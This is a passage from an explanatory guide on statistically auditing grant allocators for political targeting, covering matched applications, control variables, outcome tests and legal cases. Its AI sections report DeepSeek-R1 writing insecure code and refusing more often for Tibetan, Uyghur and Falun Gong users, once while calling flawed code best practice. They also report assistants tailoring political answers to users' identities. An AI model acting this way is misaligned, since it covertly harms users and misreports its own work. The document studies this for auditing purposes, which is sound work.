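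It also helps to include some pairs with the same address, to see how often decisions differ by chance. *Discrimination in Metropolitan Housing Markets* describes a similar check from 2000. American researchers sent three testers, two of them of the same race, to the same agent and used differences in how the agent treated those two to measure random variation.

Submitting invented applications can be illegal. HUD notes that testers can't lawfully put false information in a rental or loan application. A fake grant application could also take money from a real household. The auditor should get written permission or a court order, and preferably submit the applications to a copy of the allocator, after checking that the copy matches the version in use.

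In the Dibao experiment described earlier, Chen, Pan and Xu avoided part of this problem by asking officials only for information (reported in full in *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, 2016). They still had to invent identity numbers for the roughly 10 percent of county websites that required one. Their universities' ethics boards approved the deception in advance.

### A worked example

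Suppose the auditor submits 500 pairs to the town's allocator, with these results.

| | Approved with the other address | Refused with the other address |
|---|---|---|
| Approved with the District N address | 355 | 15 |
| Refused with the District N address | 45 | 85 |

The address made no difference in 440 of the 500 pairs. In 45 pairs the allocator refused only the application with the District N address, and in 15 it refused only the one with the other address. The net gap is (45 − 15) / 500, or 6 percentage points.

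To check whether chance could explain the gap, the auditor can use McNemar's test, which counts only the pairs with different decisions. If the allocator had no preference between the addresses, each of the 60 pairs would be like a coin toss, and about 30 would fall on each side. The statistic is

(45 − 15)² / (45 + 15) = 15

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 about 5 percent of the time. It would produce a split at least as uneven as 45 to 15 about once in 7,000 audits.

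The 95 percent confidence interval for the gap runs from 3 to 9 points. If the auditor had ignored the pairing and compared 370 approvals with 400, differences between the households would have added noise and widened the interval to about 1 to 11 points. An 80 percent chance of detecting a 6-point gap requires about 260 pairs. The same chance of detecting a 3-point gap requires about 1,040 pairs if decisions still differ in 12 percent of them. Both numbers are far below the 12,600 real households needed to find the town's 8.2-point gap with a random sample.

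The auditor should publish both the 45 and the 15. Housing researchers call the share of tests that favour the white tester the *gross measure*, and subtract the share that favour the minority tester to get the *net measure*. Oh and Yinger report that in 2012 agents favoured white renters over Black renters in 28.4 percent of tests and Black renters in 19.6 percent, a net difference of 8.8 points. The gross measure includes accidents, such as an agent letting a flat between the two visits. The net measure removes accidents that are equally likely to hurt either tester, but it understates discrimination if agents systematically favour minority testers in some neighbourhoods.

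The 6-point gap comes from the auditor's invented households. Among real applicants, District N's approval rate is 20 points lower. Roof condition and features that the auditor held equal, such as complaint records, might explain some of the difference. The invented households may also include too many clear-cut cases. If the address lowered real applicants' approval rate by 6 points, it would account for 0.06 × (0.500 − 0.092), or about 2.4 points, of the 8.2-point gap between dissidents and others.

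The auditor should test for differences in both directions, because a suspected proxy can also bring better treatment, as the veiled threat of collective action did in the Dibao experiment. In the same experiment, Chen and colleagues found that threatening to report the matter to higher officials raised the reply rate by 8 percentage points. Claiming long-standing loyalty to the Communist Party raised it by 4, though that increase could be due to chance.

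### Amount, delay and quality

An allocator can approve both applications in a pair and still favour one, so the auditor should also record the amount, waiting time and quality of the help.

A comparison of amounts depends on how the auditor treats refusals. Suppose every approved household in the example gets $5,000. A comparison of only the approved applications would show no difference. If the auditor counts each refusal as zero, the average is $3,700 with the District N address and $4,000 with the other. It is best to report both comparisons, because the first shows whether the allocator pays successful applicants from District N less, and the second shows how much an application from there receives on average.

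To measure delay, the auditor should decide in advance when to check for an answer. Chen and colleagues checked after 10 and 20 working days. Applications still pending at the last check should stay in the results as pending, because a study that dropped them would miss delays like the American tax agency's.

The quality of replies is harder to measure than the reply rate, but sometimes it is the only thing that differs. Hemker and Rink (2017), in *Multiple Dimensions of Bureaucratic Discrimination*, sent requests to all German welfare offices and randomly varied five traits of the sender. According to The Local, they sent 408 e-mails in 2014 and 2015, asking which documents an application for unemployment benefit required. Offices were about equally likely to reply regardless of the sender's traits, but people who appeared not to be German got significantly worse answers. Someone who gets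 an incomplete list may send the wrong papers or give up, and the office would have no refusal on record.

The person scoring the quality shouldn't know which version they are reading. For example, if the town's allocator writes instructions for builders, a roofer could rate those instructions with the addresses removed.

### Insecure code from DeepSeek-R1

Language models can give some people worse help without refusing anyone. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a test of DeepSeek-R1, a model released in January 2025 by the Chinese company DeepSeek. CrowdStrike's researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and combined each with 121 different contexts. Most of the contexts described whom the code was for, and none had any bearing on how to do the task. The researchers submitted each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts.

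The model's answers contained vulnerable code 19 percent of the time when the prompt had no added context, political or otherwise. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the share with severe flaws rose to 27.2 percent. Mentions of Uyghurs or of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code. The model refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 percent of cases, whereas Western models almost always complied.

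A group can look elsewhere for help after a refusal, but it may not notice flaws in code it receives. For dissidents, a website that exposes the group's members could be far more dangerous than no website. In one example, the model wrote payment software for a financial institution in Tibet. It put secret values directly in the code and made errors that would have stopped the program from running, but described the code as following PayPal's best practices. In another, it built a web application for Uyghurs with a working sign-up page and an account management panel, but left out any check on who was logged in, so anyone could open the panel and see the users' data. CrowdStrike repeated this request several times and found severe flaws every time. Requests for a football fan club's website also produced flaws, but much less serious ones.

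The findings may not apply to the newer models DeepSeek has since released. CrowdStrike sells security software, so it benefits when customers worry about insecure code. It also used another language model to score the answers, and that model was 91 percent accurate at identifying vulnerable code when checked against a person's scores for 85 of them. If the scoring model made the same kinds of errors in every context, they would tend to hide a real difference, but if the word "Tibet" biased its scoring, the errors could create a false one.

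Each variant received 250 answers, so 27.2 percent is 68 answers, with a margin of error of at least 5 points. About six of the 121 variants would differ from the baseline at the 5 percent significance level by chance alone. The result for Tibet would be weak evidence by itself, but it is more convincing alongside similar results for two other groups that the Chinese government considers sensitive.

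CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code for these groups. It suggests that training the model to follow the Communist Party's values may have led it to associate the groups' names with something bad, and that this unintentionally affected its code, but it says it doesn't have enough information to establish the cause. A matched test can show that a model gives a group worse help even when nobody, including the developer, knows why.

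A housing office might use a model similar to a coding assistant to explain its decisions, list missing documents or draft appeals. Even if the model doesn't decide who gets a grant, an applicant with a politically sensitive address or employer could get worse help with all of these.

### When a system doesn't answer

An auditor also has to decide what counts as a refusal. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 conversations with six AI systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek. The scripted users were identical except for a randomly assigned political identity, which they revealed while chatting. Each user then asked a question, such as whether abortion should be legal, and pressed twice for a direct answer. A separate group of users asked without revealing anything about themselves.

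The experiment tests political answers rather than allocation, so it doesn't show that any of these systems would deny someone a benefit. Its method is still useful because Timoneda treated refusal as an outcome instead of as missing data. Refusals included answers that described both sides without endorsing either.

On abortion, Google's Gemma refused to take a position with any user. Anthropic's Claude took one in 35 percent of its answers to strongly conservative users and 3 percent of its answers to everyone else. If Timoneda had scored refusals as neutral, both systems would have looked balanced, although only Gemma treated all users alike.

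A benefits chatbot might reply "please contact the office" to some applicants and give others a full answer. An auditor who compared only the full answers could conclude that the chatbot was fair even if critics of the town hall almost never got one.

Timoneda also asked about a harmless subject, whether pineapple belongs on pizza. All six systems adjusted their answers to the user's taste, which shows that they could adapt to a user even if they held back on politics. In the town, an auditor could make a harmless change to an application, for example by changing the house number but not the street. If that changes as many decisions as moving the household to District N, the allocator may be erratic rather than biased against the district.

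The results can change when a developer updates a system. In February 2026, xAI's Grok 3 answered liberal users more often than conservative ones and adapted its answers to both groups. By July, Grok 4.3 was more willing to answer conservatives and adapted only to them. With refusals scored as neutral, the average position moved only from 5.10 to 4.72 on a scale from 0 to 10. Grok 3 is no longer available, so Timoneda could make this comparison only because records of the earlier conversations still existed. An auditor should keep the applications and replies, and repeat the test after each update.

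Timoneda's study also has limits. Two language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored the answers, and both were among the systems tested. The main results held when Timoneda used either judge alone, but only GPT-5.5 scored the comparison of Grok versions. Some results rest on few answers because several systems refused so often.

### Unrealistic applicants

Changing one feature can produce an applicant who couldn't exist. If District N has only blocks of flats, an application for a cottage there might look like fraud, so a refusal wouldn't show how the allocator treats real residents. The auditor should use combinations that occur in real records, or ask people who know the district to check the forms. An allocator might also recognise a test and treat the invented applicants better than real ones.

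Changing several features together, such as the address, the doctor and the children's school, can be more realistic. The auditor then learns whether the allocator treats the whole profile differently, but not which feature is responsible.

### Proxies that work only together

Changing one feature at a time can miss a proxy that combines two features. In the earlier example of a town divided by a river, dissident families live on one bank and send their children to school on the other. Suppose an allocator refuses every family whose home and school are on opposite banks and approves everyone else. An auditor submits 500 pairs of applications that differ only in address. Both applications list the east school in half the pairs and the west school in the other half. The allocator refuses the west address in the first half and the east address in the second, so each address is refused 250 times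 and the overall refusal rates show no difference.

| | East-bank address | West-bank address |
|---|---|---|
| 250 pairs with the east school | Approved | Refused |
| 250 pairs with the west school | Refused | Approved |

The allocator refuses 250 applications only when they carry the west-bank address and another 250 only when they carry the east-bank address. The net gap and McNemar's statistic are both zero, even though the address changed the decision in every pair. An auditor would see the problem by counting the changed decisions or by looking at each school's results separately.

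The remedy is to test combinations. CrowdStrike did this to some extent, since its 27.2 percent figure came from combining an industrial control system with a location in Tibet. There are usually too many combinations to test them all, so the auditor has to choose the most plausible ones, perhaps from the worksheet of features that reveal dissent.

### Long personal histories

Matched applications work best when the allocator uses only the information on the form. They work badly when it also uses years of payments, messages, complaints and contacts, because an auditor can't convincingly invent that history. HUD describes a similar limit in housing, where testers can't check how a landlord treats existing tenants because they can't pose as people the landlord already knows.

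One partial solution is to use real histories. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, took 8,011 conversations between 1,396 people and various language models and placed each one before the same questions, including whether the user qualified for a US government benefit. The questions contained all the relevant facts, so the earlier conversation shouldn't have affected the answer. But the two models they tested, versions of Llama3 and Qwen3, were less likely to tell women and non-binary people than men that they qualified.

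An auditor could collect letters from volunteers, some of whom have publicly criticised the town hall, add the same repair application to each person's letters, and compare the allocator's decisions. The auditor would need to protect the volunteers' identities and, ideally, run the test on a copy of the allocator that its owners don't control.

This is less precise than changing one feature. Kearney and colleagues adjusted for some differences between people, such as age and ethnicity, but the conversations also differed in subject and style, and some users may have stated their identity openly. The conversations were also short, averaging 3.4 turns. A housing office may have dealt with a family for ten years, and a few letters can't reproduce that record. An auditor without access to the model has to compare real applicants to find out how the allocator responds to a long record.

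## Comparing people with equal need

When an auditor compares real applicants, the allocator's owners can always reply that dissidents got fewer grants because they needed fewer. The fifth step of an audit checks this by comparing households with equal need. Statisticians call a feature held equal in such a comparison a *control variable*. The choice of control variables can decide the result. In the town, one choice removes the 8.2-point gap completely and another leaves all of it.

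### Too many controls, or too few

If the auditor compares dissidents only with other households in the same district, the gap is zero, because dissidents fare the same as their neighbours. But the allocator disadvantages dissidents through their district, so holding district equal removes the effect the auditor is looking for. This error is called *included-variable bias*. The comparison can't show whether the penalty on the whole district is justified.

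Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, in *Supporting Information for Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions*, illustrate the error with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 case in which the US Supreme Court ruled against an employer that required a high-school diploma for promotion. In their simplified version, workers without a diploma are never promoted, and workers with one have a chance of promotion that rises with experience and averages 50 percent. If 70 percent of white workers and 30 percent of Black workers have a diploma, 35 percent of white workers and 15 percent of Black workers get promoted. An analyst who controlled for both diploma and experience would find no difference between the races. But the diploma had little to do with job performance, and the court held the policy illegal because of its effects, regardless of the company's intent.

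The opposite error is *omitted-variable bias*, or leaving out a legitimate reason for a difference. If dissidents have sounder roofs and the auditor ignores roof condition, fair treatment will look like discrimination. Mortgage lenders complained of this flaw in the public loan records before the Boston Fed collected the missing details.

An auditor therefore can't safely default to using every available control, or to using none. A starting point is to control for every feature that the published rules count as need, and no others.

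### Two towns with the same approval rates

Suppose the rules sort roofs into high need and low need. The table describes two versions of the town, which differ only in District N.

| | Households in high need | Approval, high need | Approval, low need | Approval overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsewhere, both versions | 75% | 90% | 50% | 80% |
| District N, version A | 25% | 90% | 50% | 60% |
| District N, version B | 75% | 65% | 45% | 60% |

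In version A, the allocator treats everyone with the same need alike, and District N gets fewer grants because its roofs are better. In version B, the roofs in District N are as bad as elsewhere, and the allocator refuses many more of the households there that need help. Both versions produce the same overall approval rates, 80 and 60 percent, so nobody could use the district totals to tell them apart.

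If dissidents in each area need repairs as often as their neighbours do, the gap between dissidents and others depends on the comparison as follows.

| Households compared | Gap in version A | Gap in version B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 8.2 points | 8.2 points |
| Same district | 0 | 0 |
| Same need | 0 | 8.2 points |
| Same need and same district | 0 | 0 |

An auditor can tell the two versions apart only by comparing households with equal need. In version A, 50 percent of dissident households are in high need, compared with 70.4 percent of others. High need raises the chance of approval by 40 points, so the difference in need accounts for the whole 8.2-point gap (0.204 × 0.40). In version B, 75 percent of both groups are in high need, so need explains none of the gap. Dissidents are 10.2 points less likely to get a grant among households in high need and 2.0 points less likely among those in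 low need, for a weighted average of 8.2 points. The auditor would still have to consider other reasons that the rules allow, such as incomplete applications, before calling this targeting.

To find out which version is true, the auditor needs a survey of need that doesn't rely on the housing office, whose inspections might be biased. Independent surveyors would inspect the roofs of a random sample of applicants, including refused households, without knowing any of the decisions. A sample of 50 roofs in District N would be enough to tell the versions apart. The margin of error for the share in high need would be about 12 points, so the estimate should fall between 13 and 37 percent in version A and between 63 and 87 percent in version B. Measuring the penalty itself requires a larger sample. With 200 roofs in District N and 200 elsewhere, about 150 in each sample would be in high need in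 version B, and the 25-point difference in their approval rates would have a margin of error of about 9 points.

Version A is fair by the published rules, but people in District N might not see it that way. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, study gaps between groups that arise even when an agency treats everyone in the same category of need alike. They find that the size of the gap depends on how scarce the resource is and how the gap is measured. Suppose the town in version A served all high-need households first and drew lots within each category. With 78,000 grants, 82 percent of households elsewhere and 45 percent of those in District N would get one. With 7,000 grants, the shares would fall to 7.5 and 2.5 percent. The difference falls from 37 points to 5, while the ratio rises from 1.8 to 3. Moon and Guha show that under strict ranking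 the ratio can grow without limit as resources become scarce. An auditor should publish both figures, because owners who want to play down a gap can otherwise pick whichever looks smaller.

### Risk-adjusted regression

In real files, roofs rarely fall into two neat groups. The files contain many features, such as the age of the house, photographs and storm reports, and most carry a little information about need and a little about other things. District N might have older houses, for example, so the district code carries some legitimate information. Jung and colleagues developed *risk-adjusted regression* for this situation. In this method, a feature can explain a difference in decisions only to the extent that it predicts need.

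The auditor first estimates each household's need by training a model on households whose roofs someone has checked, using all the legitimate information available before the decision. The model can use the district code, since at this stage the code can affect only the estimate of need. If the checks come from builders, who see only the roofs that the town pays to mend, the auditor has to assume that a refused household is as needy as an approved one with the same recorded features. A survey that includes refused households avoids this assumption.

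Second, the auditor compares decisions at equal estimated need, with no other controls:

log-odds of approval = g(estimated need) + θ × dissident

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of approval divided by the chance of refusal. The function g is a curve the auditor fits to the data, "dissident" is 1 for dissident households and 0 for others, and θ is the disparity that remains. If θ is zero, dissidents and others with the same estimated need have the same chance of approval.

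Third, the auditor tests how wrong the estimates of need would have to be to change the conclusion.

The researchers tried the method on 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers may frisk someone they stop if they think the person has a weapon, so the counterpart of need is the probability that a frisk would find one. The researchers trained a model on people officers frisked in 2008 and 2009, then used it to estimate this probability for everyone stopped in 2010 and 2011, frisked or not.

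| Controls | Odds of a frisk for Black and Hispanic pedestrians, relative to white pedestrians |
|---|---|
| None | About 1.7 |
| Everything recorded before the frisk | About 1.2 |
| Estimated risk only | About 2 |

Most of the disparity disappeared when the analysis included every control. One of these was "furtive movements", a reason officers could tick on a form, which correlated with race but poorly predicted who had a weapon. The analysis with no controls also understated the disparity, because stopped white people were more likely to be armed (2.7 percent, compared with 1.5 percent of Black people and 1.7 percent of Hispanic people). So omitting a legitimate factor can hide unequal treatment as well as create the appearance of it.

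Officers may have had good reason to frisk more people in some neighbourhoods. When the researchers also controlled for the police precinct and the type of location, the odds ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.6 for Hispanic pedestrians and stayed at about 2.0 for Black pedestrians. These may be underestimates, because controlling for location can reintroduce included-variable bias.

The researchers also built an artificial dataset in which they knew the true disparity. Race had no direct effect on frisks, but the simulated officers responded to features that had little to do with weapons. At equal risk, the odds of a frisk were 1.6 times as high for Black pedestrians as for white ones, and 1.7 times as high for Hispanic pedestrians. Risk-adjusted regression recovered these numbers almost exactly from a sample of 100,000, whereas the analysis with every control found almost no disparity. In the town,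 an allocator that responds to the district but not to dissent would produce the same pattern.

### How wrong the estimate of need can be

Officers may notice things that they don't write down, such as an evasive answer. To allow for this, the researchers imagined an unrecorded factor that tripled both the odds of a frisk and the odds that the person had a weapon, and that could be common or rare in any racial group. Even in the worst case, Black and Hispanic pedestrians were still more likely to be frisked than white pedestrians with the same risk. A test on the artificial data supported the choice of tripling. When the researchers hid 20 important variables, an allowance of this size more than covered the resulting error.

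The later version of the method replaces these assumptions with a single number, ε, the largest average error the analyst considers plausible in the risk estimates. An algorithm then searches for the smallest and largest disparities consistent with an average error of at most ε and with what officers found on the people they searched.

The housing office in version B might object that the surveyors exaggerated the damage in District N. If the allocator had applied the 90 and 50 percent rates there, an overall rate of 60 percent would mean that only 25 percent of the district's households were in high need. The surveyors found 75 percent, so they would have to have wrongly rated 5,000 roofs out of 10,000. An auditor can ask the office for evidence of errors on that scale.

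A town-wide average can also mislead when errors are concentrated in one district. Those 5,000 roofs are 5 percent of the town's 100,000, so if high need counts as 1 and low need as 0, the average error is 0.05. An auditor who allowed an average error of that size across the town could not rule out version A, even though version A requires half of the ratings in District N to be wrong. It is better to set a separate error limit for each district.

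The method also works best when a decision has a clear, measurable purpose. For example, an officer either finds a weapon or doesn't, but people can disagree about who most needs home care. A single value of θ can also hide how a disparity varies with the level of need. In New York, officers frisked low-risk Hispanic people more often than low-risk Black people, but the reverse was true at high risk. In version B, the penalty for living in District N is 25 points at high need and 5 points at low need, and an auditor should report both.

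### Outcome tests

An auditor who doesn't know how needy the refused households were can use Gary Becker's *outcome test*, which compares the success rates of decisions for different groups. For repair grants, the success rate is the share of approved roofs that builders find in high need of repair. If approved households in District N were needier than those approved elsewhere, the allocator would seem to have applied a higher threshold of need there.

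The outcome test has the same weakness as the argument from average default rates in the Boston dispute. Discrimination means applying different thresholds to different groups, but a success rate is an average over everyone above the threshold, so it can differ between groups even when the threshold is the same. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, give an example from traffic stops. Suppose white drivers have either a 1 percent or a 75 percent chance of carrying contraband, Black drivers have either a 1 percent or a 50 percent chance, and officers search anyone with at least a 10 percent chance. Searches of white drivers then succeed 75 percent of the time and searches of Black drivers only 50 percent. An analyst would conclude that officers search Black drivers on weaker suspicion, even though they apply the same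 rule to both groups.

Looking at search rates as well doesn't always help. In another of their examples, officers search 71 percent of red drivers and 64 percent of blue drivers, and find contraband in 39 percent and 44 percent of those searches, respectively. These numbers would arise if officers searched red drivers at a suspicion threshold of 30 percent and blue drivers at 35 percent, which is harsher on red drivers. They would also arise if the threshold for blue drivers were 25 percent, which is harsher on blue drivers, and guilty and innocent blue drivers were easier to tell apart.

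Applicants' expectations could have a similar effect in a grant scheme. Dissidents who expect a refusal may apply only when their roof is close to collapse. Approved dissidents would then be needier than other approved households even if the allocator applied the same threshold to everyone.

In the town, the outcome test gives the wrong answer in both versions.

| Share of approved households in high need | Version A | Version B |
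|---|---|---|
| District N | 37.5% | 81.3% |
| Elsewhere | 84.4% | 84.4% |

An auditor would wrongly conclude that the allocator favours District N, since it gives grants to less needy households there. In version A, those households are less needy only because the district has better roofs. In version B, the allocator disfavours District N. It refuses needy households there so often, and with so little regard to their need, that the ones it approves are not especially needy.

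Simoiu and colleagues try to solve the problem by estimating the thresholds and the distribution of risk together. They applied this *threshold test* to 4.5 million stops by the 100 largest police departments in North Carolina and found that the ordinary outcome test can mislead with real data. But their estimates require assumptions about the shape of the distributions and how these vary between departments, and a town with a single allocator has no data from other departments to inform the estimates.

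In *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, Gaebler and Goel (2024) propose the simpler remedy of reporting discrimination only when a group has both a lower approval rate and a higher success rate. They prove that this conclusion is correct if, among people with the same probability of success, the share who belong to a given group only rises or only falls as that probability rises. This condition tends to hold when decision-makers find it equally hard to judge members of each group. It held approximately in data on lending, law schools, bail and policing. Gaebler and Goel applied the test to 2.8 million police stops by 56 Californian agencies and found widespread discrimination in searches of Black and Hispanic people.

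When the condition fails, both tests can wrongly indicate discrimination. Gaebler and Goel describe a lender that requires every applicant to have at least a 50 percent chance of repaying. It lends to 50 percent of applicants in one group and 38 percent in another. Of those who receive loans, 62 percent in the first group and 67 percent in the second repay. Both tests point to discrimination against the second group, although the lender applied the same requirement to both groups. The rates differ because the second group's applicants are easier to sort into good and bad risks. Hasty inspections in District N could also violate the condition, since the allocator would know less about need there.

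If the combined test finds no discrimination, that is not evidence of fairness. District N has a lower approval rate in both versions of the town, but its success rate is lower too, so the test finds nothing in either. That result is correct for version A, but in version B the test misses a 25-point penalty. A survey of need is much more useful than either test when an auditor can afford one.

### Energy grants and how states voted

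A recent American lawsuit shows how hard it can be to establish equal need, or equal merit, when the allocator's owners don't admit what they did. On 1 October 2025, the White House budget director, Russell Vought, announced that the government was cancelling nearly $8 billion of climate funding and listed 16 states, none of which had voted for President Trump in 2024. The next day, the Department of Energy announced that it had ended hundreds of awards, saying the projects did too little for the country's energy supply, were not economically viable and were a poor investment of public money.

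In *City of Saint Paul, Minnesota v. Wright* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia counted 315 ended awards. One recipient was in Canada, and all the others were in states that had not voted for the president. The department had kept similar awards elsewhere. In a programme to monitor methane in Appalachia, it cancelled awards to recipients in California and Illinois but kept substantively identical ones in Oklahoma and Pennsylvania. These awards are close to the matched applications an auditor would otherwise have to invent.

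Six recipients, including the city of Saint Paul, sued over seven grants worth $27.6 million. Before the trial, the government signed a stipulation, a statement of facts that both sides accept. In it, the government admitted that "a primary reason" for choosing which awards to end that October was whether the recipient was in a "Blue State", meaning one that tends to elect Democrats or has recently elected them. It also admitted that the seven grants were comparable to some it had not ended.

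On 12 January 2026, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that the government had violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. He applied the most lenient standard, under which a distinction between groups need only be rationally connected to a legitimate purpose. Nobody disputed that aligning grants with the department's priorities was a legitimate purpose, but the government could not explain how distinguishing states by their vote served it. The government compared the cancellations to politicians' ordinary efforts to secure money for their districts. Mehta answered that such spending can be rationally connected to a legitimate purpose, but that the government had shown no such connection for its division of the states. He also stressed that political considerations alone do not make an agency's decision unconstitutional.

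The recipients lost their other claim, that the government had punished political views protected by the First Amendment. The judge held that they lacked standing because they were relying on the rights of voters in their states rather than their own. Some of those voters had supported the president, and the recipients couldn't show that they shared the interests of millions of people whose views they didn't know. A rough proxy can therefore make a claim of retaliation harder to bring, because it harms many people besides its targets. A tenant might face the same difficulty if she sued on behalf of all the dissidents in District N, but she wouldn't need to represent anyone else if she sued over her own refusal and her own criticism.

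The government reinstated the seven grants. On 3 April, in the second opinion in *City of Saint Paul, Minnesota v. Wright* (2026), the judge refused to forbid similar decisions in future. The government had made no binding promise not to repeat the violation, but the recipients had not shown an imminent threat of a repeat. A separate order that day kept the seven cancellations void but did not cover the other 308 awards. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for the case showed no appeal as of 22 July 2026.

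The equal protection ruling rested almost entirely on the stipulation. The government had conceded the reason for its choice and agreed that the grants were comparable. It had even agreed that this reason would be legally sufficient if the court found it to be true. The judge called the case unique because of these concessions.

Without the admission, an auditor would first have needed the full list of awards that officials considered. The recipients alleged that there were more than 600, spread across the country. That number came from a list in a news article, which the government would not authenticate, and the judge made no finding about the number. The auditor would have needed the full list to see where the awards were, because 314 of 315 cancellations in certain states would be less surprising if most of the awards under review were there. Chance would still be a poor explanation,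 since even if those states had 95 percent of the awards, a random choice of 315 would include no more than one from elsewhere only about once in 600,000 tries.

It would have been harder to rule out a legitimate reason that happened to correlate with how states voted. For instance, states that vote for Democrats might have more electric-vehicle projects, which the department might consider a poor use of money. An auditor could ask engineers to rate every award against the department's stated criteria, with the recipients' names and locations removed, and then compare cancellations among equally rated projects. The auditor should not control for the state, because that would hide the pattern, just as controlling for the district does in the town.

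Even a clear result might not have won the case. Under the lenient standard, the government can defend a decision on any rational ground, including one nobody thought of at the time. In an earlier case about an energy loan, the same court held that an allegation of political favouritism could not by itself defeat an otherwise rational explanation.

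## When need cannot be separated from targeting

Without an admission like the one in the energy-grant lawsuit, an auditor has to infer an allocator's reasons from records, and sometimes no amount of records can reveal them.

### Two systems with the same records

An allocator's records are the data it stores about each case, such as the district, the recorded condition of the roof and the decision. Suppose a fair system and a targeting system would each produce any given set of records with the same probability. A statistical test based only on these records would then flag both systems equally often. If it detected the targeting system 80 percent of the time, it would also wrongly flag the fair system 80 percent of the time. Collecting more records of the same kind would not help. Statisticians say that such records do not *identify* targeting.

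In version A, the fair version of the town, 25 percent of households in District N are in high need. In version C, 75 percent are in high need, the same share as elsewhere, but the housing office's surveyors record only 25 percent as high need. The allocator then applies the same approval rates to everyone, 90 percent for households recorded as high need and 50 percent for those recorded as low need.

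| District N, 10,000 households | Version A | Version C |
|---|---|---|
| Actual high need | 2,500 | 7,500 |
| Recorded high need | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Approved, recorded high need | 2,250 | 2,250 |
| Approved, recorded low need | 3,750 | 3,750 |

The two versions differ only in the first row, which isn't in the records. In version C, 5,000 households in high need have a low rating, and 2,000 of them miss a grant they would have received with an accurate rating. But adjusting for recorded need removes the 8.2-point gap between dissidents and others in both versions. Reading the allocator's formula would not expose the bias, and neither would matched applications that state the same damage, because the bias enters before the file reaches the allocator.

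*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) describes a similar pair of cases, which can be read as two lenders. The first scores applicants by adding a stand-in for group membership, such as the language they speak at home, to a measure of financial activity. The second scores them by income alone. Only the first seems to be profiling people, yet group, score and repayment are related in exactly the same way in both cases, and 88 percent of one group and 12 percent of the other would repay. Records of those three variables alone would not let an auditor tell the lenders apart, but records of which features went into the score would.

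Adding features to the records doesn't always remove the limit. The proof by Kilbertus and colleagues, mentioned earlier, holds even if the auditor has already decided which influences on a decision are acceptable. Their example requires different causes to produce exactly matching statistics. Statisticians often assume this coincidence away, but Kilbertus and colleagues argue that it can arise naturally when someone designs a predictor.

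Some methods, such as the threshold test, give a definite answer anyway, but part of that answer comes from their assumptions. Reporting the whole range of results that fit the data is safer, as Kallus and colleagues do when group membership is unknown. In the town, the actual share in high need could be anywhere from 25 to 75 percent, so targeting could account for 0 to 8.2 points, or more if the roofs in District N are worse than elsewhere.

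Outside inspection would quickly narrow the range. If independent surveyors visited 100 randomly chosen applicants in District N, they should find between about 17 and 33 roofs in high need in version A, and between 67 and 83 in version C. The chance of finding 50 or more in version A is less than one in a million. The surveyors should also inspect some roofs elsewhere, to show that they aren't just stricter than the office. Builders' reports could provide a cheaper check, because in version C builders would find high need in two-thirds of the approved homes that the office had rated low.

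*Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) notes that an analyst can check certain definitions of fairness whenever they know the true mechanisms. Inspection supplies the missing part of the mechanism here by showing how surveyors rate roofs. In the next four cases, an auditor can measure every roof and pipe correctly and still not know whether the allocator is targeting anyone.

### Everyone with the same need has protested

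*Overlap* means that the data include both dissidents and people who aren't dissidents but have the same need. Suppose one estate of 400 households has old iron pipes, and every household there has signed a public letter attacking the housing office over the pipes. Nobody elsewhere has iron pipes or signed the letter. The office takes 12 weeks to repair a leak on the estate and 4 weeks elsewhere.

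| Average wait for a repair | Iron pipes | Modern pipes |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the letter | 12 weeks | No households |
| Did not sign | No households | 4 weeks |

The eight-week delay may occur because iron pipes need parts that take that long to arrive, or because the office is making its critics wait. Either explanation would produce this table, and an inspection would only confirm that the pipes are iron. A regression can't divide the eight weeks between iron pipes and protest, because the two always occur together. If the auditor leaves one out, the regression attributes all eight weeks to the other.

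Even if ten households on the estate hadn't signed, comparing them with the rest might not help, because officials who resented the whole estate could make them wait 12 weeks too. Earlier waiting times are also a poor guide, since slow repairs may be what people were protesting about. The auditor could look for another town with iron pipes and no protest, but its office may have more plumbers. The auditor still wouldn't know how long this office would have made an estate with iron pipes wait if nobody there had protested.

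### Earlier refusals have changed present need

Suppose the grant rules exclude roofs too damaged to be worth repairing. Outside surveyors find that 20 percent of roofs in District N are this damaged, compared with 5 percent elsewhere, and the office applies the rule correctly. Builders in the district may have used poor materials, or the office may have refused grants to residents there for ten years because of their politics, until small leaks ruined the roofs. The surveyors would find the same damage and the auditor would find the same decisions this year under either explanation.

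If the office kept its old files, an auditor could use them to check whether it had refused repairs to roofs that were still repairable, but not to determine exactly how each roof would have aged with a repair. An audit that adjusts only for present need would treat the results of past targeting as a legitimate reason for refusal.

This problem arose, in connection with race, in a dispute over drinking water in Jackson, Mississippi. The city issued more than 750 boil-water notices between 2016 and 2020, and in 2020 it estimated that it was losing 40 to 50 percent of its water to leaks. In 2022 flooding and pump failures left more than 150,000 people without safe running water. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and nine residents complained that the state had deprived the city of funds as its population changed. Jackson was about 56 percent Black in 1990 and is about 82 percent Black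 now.

EPA (2024), the federal environmental regulator, investigated a discrimination complaint against Mississippi's health department, which runs a cheap loan programme for water systems. The EPA found no significant relationship between race and loan size, either in total or per resident, across the state's communities and over time. It closed the complaint for insufficient evidence of discrimination. NAACP (2024) condemned the decision and repeated its allegations.

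EPA said its investigation did not comprehensively assess why the water system had deteriorated, and its authority did not extend to the governor or the legislature. Its finding is evidence about one department's loans and can't establish what condition the pipes would be in if the state had made different decisions over several decades.

### Dissidents dispute the definition of need

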